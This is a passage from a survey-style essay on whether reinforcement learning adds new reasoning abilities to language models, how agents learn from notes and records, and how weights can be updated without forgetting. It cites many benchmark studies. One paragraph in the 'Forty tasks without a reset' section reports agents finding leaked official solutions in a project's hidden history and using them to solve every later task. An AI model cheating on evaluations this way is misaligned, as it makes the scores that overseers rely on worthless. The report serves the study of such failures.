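Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in a model's answers the gain from reinforcement learning arises. They had a 4-billion-weight base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems and inserted the trained model's choice of token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", with no other change, raised accuracy to 13.2%. With 256 attempts, the base model with replaced tokens solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

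So the base model could produce most of a solution once a few tokens had been chosen for it. It would not have chosen those tokens itself, since inserting its own most likely token at the same places gave only 14.7%. One can call this selection because the base model could have made either choice, but choosing well at those points is also a skill.

### Longer training and lucky guesses

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA replied in *ProRL* (2025) that reward training needs more time. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for much longer than usual. GRPO keeps the model close to a reference copy, so they periodically updated that copy to let the model keep changing. They reported that the trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had.

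In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the released ProRL models with thousands of attempts per problem. Four of them had worked on *ProRL*, so they were testing their own earlier work. The second version of the model found 48 correct solutions that the starting model had missed, 39 of them outside mathematics, but it missed 175 that the starting model had found. On the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts, while a ProRL model solved 83.3%.

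The AIME comparison is weak evidence because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting a given answer at least once in 1,024 tries, and a 99.97% chance in 8,192. Models don't guess uniformly at random, but some of their rare successes are surely luck. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are right. *Learning from Less* (2026) cites their finding that reward training does extend a model's reasoning by this measure.

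Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the base model's successful answers to the hardest problems it solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and five of six AIME problems, setting aside a seventh as unclear. Base models also caught up in programming, where a program has to pass every test and guessing rarely works. Luck therefore doesn't explain the result at a few hundred attempts, but it makes comparisons at thousands of attempts hard to trust when the answers are short.

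### New skills from old ones

A test can reveal little about new abilities if the base model already solves most of the problems. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this criticism in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* and invented a task that no model could have been trained on before. The model first learned a number of made-up functions that each change a string of letters. Reward training on problems that applied two functions in a row then taught it to handle combinations it had never seen, including chains of more than two. Neither next-token training on the same data nor reward training on single functions had this effect.

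Other experiments also suggest that models learn to combine skills only when the reward depends on combining them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained to find common divisors and roots of polynomials improved at each skill but not at problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69% on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after ordinary reward training.

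Training a model on single steps can also help it solve long problems, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps with probability 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or 0.24%. If training raises the success rate for each step to 70%, the probability becomes 16.8%, about 70 times as high, although no step is new. They count this as a new ability because they would expect the base model to fail in all of 128 attempts. But with a 0.24% success rate, the base model has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024, so a researcher who allowed more attempts would conclude that it already had the ability.

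Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided much of this ambiguity by checking the steps as well as the answers. They pre-trained a small network from scratch on invented rewriting rules, such as one that might turn "dff" into "b". Each pre-training example applied one rule at a time. During reinforcement learning, the network had to reduce a longer string to a single letter, and it earned a reward of 1 if it kept to the required format and the final letter was right. The harder problems needed more single steps than would fit in its 256-token output limit.

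The pre-trained network solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reward training, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts because it had found shortcuts. For example, it could learn to turn "bae" into "a" in one step by combining a rule that turns "ae" into "c" with another that turns "bc" into "a". The researchers knew every rule, so they could confirm that these shortcuts were valid and that the pre-training data had not demonstrated them.

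Training the network only on its own successful attempts worked less well, because the network copied the invalid steps in those attempts along with the valid ones. GRPO also uses the failures, and it discourages steps that are more common in failures than in successes, just as it discouraged the publishing agent from running the same command again.

The result carried over to a pre-trained language model. After reward training, Qwen3-4B simplified 57 of 160 logic circuits that were too long to simplify in single steps, with 16 attempts at each. Before that training, it rarely simplified any of them in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also applied a shortcut that training had never required, and did so correctly in seven of nine cases.

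Some of the gain may be what Yang calls finishing, since the original network might have solved these problems one rule at a time if it had been allowed more tokens. But the trained network finished within the limit by using a procedure it had put together itself, which a count of solved problems can't show. This is the best evidence in the dispute that training with reward can produce something new, although the parts came from pre-training. Networks that had seldom seen several reductions in a row during pre-training never reliably found the shortcuts.

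### The first success

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so a model that never solves a task needs some other way to reach its first success. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used partial credit. They wrote puzzles in a new programming language, and Qwen3-4B solved none of one type in 128 attempts. Training with only pass-or-fail rewards produced no improvement. They then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed, and switched back to pass or fail after about 100 steps. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

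Easier tasks can serve the same purpose. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model that had always failed a task began to solve it once the training mixture included simpler versions. A stronger model can also serve as a teacher for problems at the limit of what the base model can do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that this raised both pass@1 and pass@256, though a teacher adds knowledge that was never in the reward.

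Sun and colleagues found that models trained to simulate bouncing balls could apply their new skills fairly well to harder and recombined versions of the task, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

### Random rewards

Some gains from reward training do not depend on the information in the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points, and rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1.

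Random rewards ought to cancel out on average. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a 1% probability can rise only to 1.2%, but one at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Random updates can therefore strengthen whatever the model already does often. This model often wrote program code as part of its reasoning, and answers with code tended to be correct more often. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers with code rose from about 65% to over 90%.

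Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model's training data had included the test problems. They gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of them. On a set of problems released later, it completed none. They then generated new arithmetic problems, on which correct rewards produced steady gains and random rewards did not.

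Memorized answers are not the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) also used newly generated problems, and they trained copies of the open model OLMo-2 saved at different stages of its development. Random rewards did little for copies saved during pre-training, but sometimes helped a great deal once the model had begun its next stage of training, on selected high-quality data. In one set of 16 runs, the best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), still describes the explanation as an open question.

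A higher score for Qwen2.5 on an old benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a reward taught the model anything. Memorization also weakens the case against reward training, because a base model that has memorized an answer is quite likely to produce it at least once in 256 attempts, which inflates its pass@k. Yue and colleagues relied heavily on Qwen2.5 and on benchmarks of this kind, though they found the same pattern with Llama.

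### AlphaZero and AlphaProof

In board games, learning from reward clearly adds abilities. AlphaZero, which Silver and others at DeepMind introduced in 2017, started from random play and learned to beat the strongest existing programs at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Yet by the strictest reading of pass@k it gained nothing, because a player who picks moves at random already has some chance of making any series of moves. With 200 legal moves to pick from each time, the chance of making a particular series of 100 moves is one in 10<sup>230</sup>. Nobody would say that this player could already play Go. The dispute about language models is therefore about how unlikely a success must be before training if making it likely is to count as adding an ability.

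AlphaZero had advantages that language models usually lack. It played against itself, so every game of Go had a winner and gave it a result to learn from, however badly both sides played. It also searched ahead during training, and its network learned to prefer the moves the search favoured to its own first choices. Yue and colleagues point out that a language model has vastly more possible actions than AlphaZero. It needs pre-training to get any reward, and pre-training then keeps it close to familiar kinds of answer.

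AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, applied AlphaZero's approach to mathematics. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Nature, 2025). AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and earns a reward only for a correct proof. Its network first trained on code, mathematical text and human-written proofs, and the roughly 80 million formal statements it practised on came from human-written problems. But it had to find the proofs of those statements itself, and then learned from the ones it found.

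For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants of the problem, such as simplified or more general versions, and trained on them while trying to solve the original. The system can't prove the original theorem at the start, so it has no success to learn from, but it can prove some of the easier variants, and what it learns from those may let it prove the original. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. Training on variants is also a clear example of useful changes to the weights during use, though it depends on a perfect checker and can take days for one problem.

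In 2026, AI models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so they do more than repeat solutions from their training data. The results are weaker evidence about the effect of reward training alone, because the models had also pre-trained on a huge amount of human mathematics, and some used long reasoning, software tools or other agents. A new proof may also be a new combination of known steps. That would still be a real discovery, and the experiment with rewriting rules gives reason to expect it.

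### What would settle it

An open training run would be more informative than another finished model. Its developers would publish the pre-training data, then test the base model on tasks invented afterwards, allowing long responses and checking the reasoning as well as the answer. They would train separate copies with pass-or-fail rewards alone, partial credit, easier tasks, or a teacher, and record when each kind of solution first appeared. Another copy would get no further training and use the same amount of computing to make more attempts.

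The number of attempts in the first test matters a lot. If a model fails *n* times in a row, one can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of 0.3%, and at that rate 100,000 training attempts would include about 300 successes for the reward to strengthen. Abdulsalam and colleagues met many of these conditions with their small network. With a large language model, one would want to know whether the list of newly solvable tasks keeps growing with further training or stops once the model has combined the skills it started with.

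## Whether notes and records make agents better over time

Reward training put useful shortcuts into the weights of Abdulsalam and colleagues' network. An agent with fixed weights has to keep its lessons elsewhere, and it mostly keeps them as text.

The simplest kind of record is a log of past attempts. Agents also write reflections on what went wrong, rules that the software loads at the start of every session, and skill files, which describe a procedure and often include a program that carries it out. The summary that replaces a full context is another such note. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that agents will rely on short notes and longer documentation, and describes software projects that already work this way.

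### One lesson, step by step

Many of these systems follow a pattern that Noah Shinn and colleagues set in 2023 with a method called Reflexion. For the publishing agent, the loop would go like this:

| Step | What happens | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | The agent tries to upload a package and gets the expired-token error. | The agent gives up before it sees the cause. |
| Judge | A check finds that the package is not in the registry. | The check passes a broken upload. |
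| Write a lesson | The model writes, "Check the token's expiry date before uploading." | The model blames the wrong cause. |
| Store | The software adds the sentence to a file. | The new text replaces something still useful. |
| Retrieve | The software puts the sentence into the context for a later upload. | The search brings back a different note. |
| Act | The agent requests a new token first. | The agent follows the note where it doesn't apply. |

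Shinn and colleagues called this verbal reinforcement learning, but it is reinforcement learning only in the broad sense. The reward affects the agent only through the verdict in the second step. Reflexion kept just the last few reflections and used them to retry the same task, so it didn't need to search through them.

Later systems carried lessons over to other tasks. *CLIN* (2023), from the Allen Institute for AI, updated a text memory after each trial in ScienceWorld, a virtual world with tasks such as growing a plant. On repeated trials it beat Reflexion by 23 percentage points. Its memory raised its score on first attempts at new tasks by 13 points, and updating the memory further added another 7.

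### When the verdict is wrong

Reflexion raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, the Python problems that talkie attempted, from 80% to 91%. The model wrote its own tests to judge each program, and only 1.4% of the programs that passed them were wrong. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77.1%, below plain GPT-4's 80.1%. The agent stops when a faulty program passes its tests, and it may rewrite a correct program that fails them.

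ReasoningBank, which Siru Ouyang and colleagues introduced in 2025, also works without being given the right answer. A language model judges whether each attempt succeeded, then writes a few short, general lessons from it, even if it failed. Before a new task, the software searches for lessons from similar tasks. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the success rates of three models were 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points higher with this memory than without any memory.

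Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE, also from 2025, keeps a single growing "playbook" of advice. Qizheng Zhang and colleagues designed it to make small edits because they had seen a model lose most of its memory when it rewrote the whole thing after every task. In one run, the text shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122 in a single step, and accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory.

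ACE beat earlier methods by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones. It can learn without known answers when the environment gives clear feedback, such as an error message from a program. Zhang and colleagues found that it could make an agent worse when it had neither known answers nor clear feedback. So all these methods need a fairly reliable way to judge results, though they differ in where that judgement comes from.

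The benefit also varies widely between tasks. *MUSE* (2026) compared several memories on scientific programming, using the same agent and the same past attempts for each. On one benchmark, the agent passed 44.8% of problems without a memory, 63.6% with ReasoningBank and 83.8% with ACE. On another, it passed 29.8% without a memory and 31.0% with either memory.

### Measuring what experience adds

A score that rises over a series of tasks doesn't prove that an agent is learning, since the later tasks may simply be easier. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each agent twice on every task, once with its earlier experience and once fresh. They measured

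gain = (r<sub>experienced</sub> − r<sub>fresh</sub>) / (r<sub>max</sub> − r<sub>fresh</sub>)

where each *r* is an average reward and r<sub>max</sub> is the highest possible one. If a fresh agent averages 0.40 out of 1 and an experienced one 0.55, the gain is 25% of the available improvement.

Each of the six domains has a hidden pattern that an agent can discover only by working in it. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews and earns more reward the fewer exploratory queries it makes. The database gives prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else, and its tables have obscure names. Halfway through, someone reorganizes the database, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true. The other domains include poker against opponents with fixed habits, sales forecasting, and working out which radio channels are in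 use from 90 successive scans.

The table gives the gain for some of the systems, averaged over the six domains, with 95% margins.

| How the agent keeps its experience | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Code, which summarizes long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Mem0, which extracts and searches memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
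| Full history in the context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Full history in the context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $50 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
| Full history in the context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than a dedicated memory. This held for Sonnet, but GPT-5.4 did as well with Mem0 as with the full history, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad. The test also favours full histories because its sequences run to tens of tasks, which mostly fit in a context window, while six months of an agent's work would not.

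The best system captured only a quarter of the possible improvement, which is a more troubling result for any kind of record. Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. No system found the pattern in the disease outbreak domain, although experts had confirmed that there was one to learn. The agents seemed to follow accidental correlations instead. The system that learned most on average made almost no progress at poker or in the software project.

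Asawa and colleagues also separated what an agent carries over from before a change, such as the reorganized database, from what it learns afterwards. Sonnet's notepad carried over the most but adapted less well to new conditions. ACE carried over almost nothing, so its gain came from repeated practice under the same conditions.

Whether memory helps also depends on whether the tasks have anything in common. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested this on programming, research and language tasks. They built some sequences so that later tasks could reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, and measured how much the earlier tasks helped. In other sequences, they left any overlap to chance.

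Agents clearly learned more with some kinds of memory than with others when the task sequences were designed to allow reuse. In the other sequences, differences between the kinds of memory were hard to detect, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made the agent worse. Poor results on unrelated tasks are therefore weak evidence against a kind of memory. Gains on tasks designed for reuse may also not carry over to a job with less repetition.

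### New subjects and changed facts

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), a study led from Berkeley, applied the same tests to notes and weight changes. It compared eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Two of them, ACE and GEPA, changed only the text in the context. GEPA rewrites a model's instructions by proposing changes and keeping those that score best. Four others trained the weights, and the remaining two compressed context or made temporary updates for each input.

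The learner goes through *K* stages in order and takes the test for every stage each time. If R<sub>i,j</sub> is its accuracy on stage *j* after it has learned stage *i*, then

backward transfer = average of (R<sub>K,k</sub> − R<sub>k,k</sub>)

forward transfer = average of (R<sub>k−1,k</sub> − R<sub>0,k</sub>)

Backward transfer is negative if the learner gets worse at old stages. Forward transfer is positive if earlier stages help with one it hasn't reached yet.

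In the first test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then about biology. GEPA improved financial accuracy by almost 40%, but lost nearly all that improvement when the model moved on to biology. ACE showed a milder version of the same pattern. Self-distillation, which here kept each new version of the model close to the previous one, was the only method to finish at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

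With GEPA, the model did badly at finance because its instructions were now tuned for biology. This loss resembles catastrophic forgetting, but the model's weights had not changed. An engineer could fix it by keeping a separate instruction file for each subject, which is much easier than restoring overwritten weights.

In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), a program-repair agent stored lessons by type of task and retrieved them only for tasks of that type. With the same lessons in the store, average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger set of 27 trials, separate stores beat a shared store by 0.063 and beat having no new notes by 0.055, so the shared store did slightly worse than no new notes. This method works only if the software can identify the type of task.

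The Berkeley study's second test used facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026. The learner had to pick up the new facts without getting worse on facts that hadn't changed. GEPA learned the most new facts, scoring 0.24 out of 1, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Among the methods that train the weights, only reward training with GRPO learned the new facts without getting worse on the unchanged ones.

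However, GRPO did badly at predicting from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days, an outcome that is mostly noise. ACE fitted past years but failed on later ones. GEPA filled its instructions with general advice about financial analysis, which did not help either.

Notes did better in a practical test with an email program, where each step depended on the one before. For example, a task might involve creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An ACE playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Success was close to zero once chains reached ten steps, with or without the playbook.

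The results for an 8-billion-parameter model that wasn't using long reasoning may not hold for much larger ones. A more capable model might ignore a biology instruction when answering a financial question. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports such a difference between two models, with Claude ignoring an irrelevant note at the start of its context and Kimi K2.5 always bringing it up.

### Forty tasks without a reset

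Most tests of memory use tasks chosen because memory should help. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) instead had agents do ordinary benchmark tasks one after another in a single session. The tasks came from GAIA2, which tests a personal assistant on a simulated phone, and SWE-Bench Pro, which uses real problems from software projects. The agents kept their conversation and files for up to 20 tasks on GAIA2 and 40 on SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers compared every result with that of a fresh agent on the same task.

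Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as fresh agents on average, while DeepSeek v4 Pro did 5.9 points worse. All three produced 20% to 60% less output per task. On the software problems, they inspected fewer files and started editing sooner. So their experience saved effort but did not make them noticeably more successful. It also made them less consistent, since the share of tasks that a model solved on every run fell in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark.

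On the phone tasks, agents saved small programs for searching contacts and messages and reused them in later tasks, along with any flaws in them. One program fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, so later tasks that reused it had the same limit. Runs that used programs like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose programs checked that they had fetched everything. The tasks may also have differed in other ways that explain some of the gap.

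Keeping more of the history lowered the models' scores. When Froger and colleagues expanded the context from 200,000 tokens to a million on the software problems, GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points lower than it did starting fresh, Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points lower, and DeepSeek 15.1. This weakens the case that a long enough context can substitute for six months of experience on the job, at least for models of that generation.

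In a trial run excluded from the results, a configuration mistake had left the official solutions readable in the project's hidden history. The experienced agents discovered this during the early tasks and solved every task from the third on. They had learned from experience how to cheat, while no fresh agent found the solutions.

Another test gave agents more scope to benefit from memory. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) had five agents build a series of predictive models, for example to forecast electricity use, with 30 minutes for most tasks. After a quarter of the time, agents that remembered earlier tasks led copies without that memory by 24 points out of 100 on average. By the deadline the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. The newest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finished 0.9 and 0.8 points behind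 their copies on average, gaps close to the variation between repeated runs.

Qin and colleagues measured efficiency by averaging the best score so far over the whole time limit, counting it as zero until the first valid solution. Experience raised this average for all five agents, with gains ranging from 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 to 21.3 for Kimi K3. With experience, Kimi K3 also produced its first solution 9.2 minutes sooner. In a half-hour task, reaching a solution that scores 80 that much earlier adds about 25 points to the average, so the quicker start could explain Kimi K3's entire gain.

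They also gave agents relevant lessons from earlier tasks, shuffled lessons, or no lessons. The relevant lessons changed where the agents started and what they tried, but they did not reliably improve the final result. One reason may be that agents without the lessons could rediscover their content within 30 minutes.

### Rewarding good use of notes

If agents use their records badly, developers can train them to do better. *Prosaic Continual Learning* sketches one way to do this. A model finishes a task and writes notes, then a new copy attempts another task with those notes. The reward is based on how both perform, minus a small penalty for length. About 89% of the follow-up tasks would be similar to the first, 10% would be unrelated and 1% would be identical. The unrelated tasks are meant to teach the model when to ignore a note.

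*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2026) supplemented the usual reward for success with a reward for writing and using skills. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, its agent achieved 8.9% higher goal completion than existing approaches and wrote 59% fewer tokens.

Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) tested only the reading of notes. Engram sells models that it trains on a customer's own information, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Claude models first wrote notes on documents and data from an invented law firm, an invented office-supplies business and Engram itself. Engram then used GRPO to train smaller open models to answer questions using these notes, rewarding accuracy and penalizing cost.

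The company reports that training improved accuracy by 7 to 20 points and that the trained models beat leading models that had the same notes. Training cost 5% to 30% as much as producing the notes. The trained models kept their advantage after 23 million tokens of later edits to the notes, which suggests that they had learned how to use notes in general, for instance when to check the original document because a note might be out of date. Some of the gain may still come from knowledge of the documents, because the training and test questions concerned the same three collections.

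Froger and colleagues trained a model on the whole problem of working with a past. They started with Muse Glimmer-30B, a model with 30 billion weights, in the middle of a session that already contained about 100,000 tokens of earlier work, much of it unsuccessful. From there it made eight different attempts at the next six tasks. The reward for task *i* was

R<sub>i</sub> = 0.85 r<sub>i</sub> + 0.15 × (average of *r* over the later tasks)

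where r<sub>i</sub> is the score on the task itself, and the last task counted only its own score. Suppose the model leaves behind a faulty program that cuts the average score on later tasks from 0.6 to 0.2. The task in which it wrote the program then loses 0.06 of its reward. Like LaMer, this passes some credit back from later attempts, but here the later attempts are at different tasks.

The model learned far more from the same training tasks when it had a long history, with its average reward rising from 0.232 to 0.443. Ordinary training on one task at a time raised the average by only 3%, from 0.537 to 0.555, because the model was already fairly good at those tasks.

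Froger and colleagues then tested it on the software problems, although the training had included only phone tasks:

| Training | Fresh session | Long session | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| Single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
| Six tasks in a row, no earlier history | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 |
| Six tasks in a row after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

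Most of the improvement came from practising with a long history in the context. Adding the sequence of tasks mainly shortened the model's output, by 21% to 41% across the benchmarks. Credit from later tasks made only a small difference. The trained model also tested its programs more often in long sessions, about 2.7 times per task instead of 1.1.

Every number in the last column is negative, meaning that even after the best training, the model did worse with its experience than without it. It had learned to avoid being misled by its past, but not to benefit from it. It did benefit on MemoryArena, where tasks depend on earlier sessions. Its success rate on physics problems there rose from 35% to 55%, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it to 25%.

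### What a note can pass on

*Prosaic Continual Learning* takes the optimistic view that notes work poorly because models have not been good enough at writing and reading them, and that better models will fix this. If half of a million-token context is reserved for the current task, the other half could hold 50 days of notes, at ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of notes per task. By then, a more capable model would be available to take over the notes and condense them.

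Some evidence suggests that stronger models, and models trained to use notes, make better use of their records. The untrained Muse model lost 20 points in long software sessions, while the much stronger Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost less than one. Reward training on the use of notes has helped in every reported attempt. But a stronger model doesn't always learn more from its records. Opus 4.7 gained less than Sonnet 4.6 on Continual Learning Bench. These studies also tested models older than GPT-6 Astra, which made very good use of its own notes in ARC-AGI-3.

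Patel replies that some skills, like those of his saxophone student, can't be written down. But agents, unlike the student, can store a skill as a program. For example, an agent can leave its successor a program that searches the contacts, and the successor can use it without understanding how it works. Patel's argument is stronger for judgement, such as a video editor's sense of when a pause has gone on too long.

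Most of the gains so far are ones both sides would expect, such as agents saving time by remembering where files are or how a database stores its prices. The two sides disagree about whether notes can make an agent better at a job once it has all the facts it needs. The results from Qin and colleagues are only a hint that they may not.

A decisive test would give three copies of one model the same few months of work. One copy would keep notes, another would have its weights trained on the same records, and a third would start each task fresh with extra computing time. The tasks would need to be hard enough that the fresh copy could not catch up before the deadline. Some would depend on facts about the workplace, and others on judgement that the experienced copies had practised but could not easily explain. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has part of this design, with five sequences of 100 subtasks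 in which an agent edits its skill files after feedback.

One would then repeat the test with each new generation of models. If the copy with notes caught up with the trained copy on both kinds of task, there would be little practical reason to change weights during use. If it caught up only on the factual tasks, Patel would be right about the other kind. The comparison also requires a way to train the second copy on a few months of one workplace's records without damaging its existing abilities.

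## Whether weights can be updated from use without loss

Training a model on a few months of one workplace's records may make it worse at things it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It may also gradually make the model worse at learning anything new, which they call loss of plasticity. Anyone who updates a model's weights for years has to avoid both problems.

### Why new lessons overwrite old ones

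A network can forget even when it has room for both the old lesson and the new one. Take a tiny network with two inputs and two weights, whose answer is

w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>

A simple network multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Both weights are 1, so it has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1. A developer then trains it to answer 0 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Only the first weight affects that answer, so training lowers it from 1 to 0. The network now answers 1 instead of 2 when both inputs are 1. Weights of 0 and 2 would have given the right answer in both cases, but training on the new case alone does not change the second weight.

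Training on both cases together does lead to the right weights. This is called replay, and in the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus provides it. Replaying everything a language model has ever read would take far too much compute, so developers look for substitutes that need less. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) mixed in text similar to the model's original training data and penalized changes in the model's output probabilities. The model learned its new task as well as with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot less than a seventh as much. With a stronger penalty, it forgot almost nothing but learned slightly less.

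### Networks that stop learning

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) trained networks on very long series of tasks. They paired up the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, which gives about half a million possible tasks, such as telling cats from houses. They trained a network on one pair, tested it on other pictures from the same pair, and then moved on to the next. The tasks don't get harder over time, so a falling score means the network is losing its ability to learn.

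On early tasks, the networks got up to 88% right. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, a simpler model with no hidden layers, and some did worse. The researchers found the same decline in a simulated robot ant that learned from rewards through Proximal Policy Optimization. They changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, and the ant coped worse after each change. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode.

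In the ant's network, the weights had kept growing and most of the units, the small calculating elements of a network, had become almost inactive. Dohare and colleagues therefore added a step to ordinary training and called the method continual backpropagation. It keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the rest of the network and resets a tiny share of the units, choosing the least useful. In a layer of 1,000 units, for example, it might reset one unit every ten steps. A reset unit gets random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero so that the reset does not change the network's output. Networks trained this way kept learning for as long as the researchers ran them. Simply penalizing large weights also helped a good deal.

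According to Sequoia Capital's summary of its 2026 interview, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The published experiments don't show this, because they tested whether networks could learn new tasks, not whether they remembered old ones, as *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the same work, states. In another of the 2024 experiments, the network had to recognize a growing number of picture categories, and the researchers kept training it on the old ones so that forgetting wouldn't affect the results. Sutton's claim is still a prediction, though a plausible one, since an estimate of which units are useful could be used to choose which to protect as well as which to reset.

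The method is also untested on large language models. Dohare and colleagues estimated that a systematic study takes a thousand to ten thousand times as much computation as training one network, which ruled out models that cost millions of dollars to train. The language-model experiments described below use three to five tasks in a row rather than thousands, so they provide some evidence about forgetting but very little about whether a model would still learn well after years of updates.

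### Why reward training forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget after reward training and after supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with each method, varying the settings. Reward training used GRPO with a pass or fail reward and no penalty for drifting from the original model. They tested the language models on abilities they already had, such as general knowledge, programming and following instructions, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

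Models trained with reward kept nearly all their older abilities while they improved at the new task. Models trained on examples could reach similar scores only by losing much of their earlier ability, most clearly in mathematics.

The researchers looked for something that would predict how much a model forgets. The best predictor was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

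KL(π<sub>0</sub> ‖ π) = Σ<sub>a</sub> π<sub>0</sub>(a) log [π<sub>0</sub>(a) / π(a)]

Here π<sub>0</sub> is the policy before training and π the policy afterwards, both measured on the new task. The KL is 0 if the two are identical, and large if the new policy rarely does what the old one often did.

The most thorough test used a small network that was shown a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity. Whatever the training method, KL explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about recognizing clothes, an unrelated task. The size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. For language models, KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

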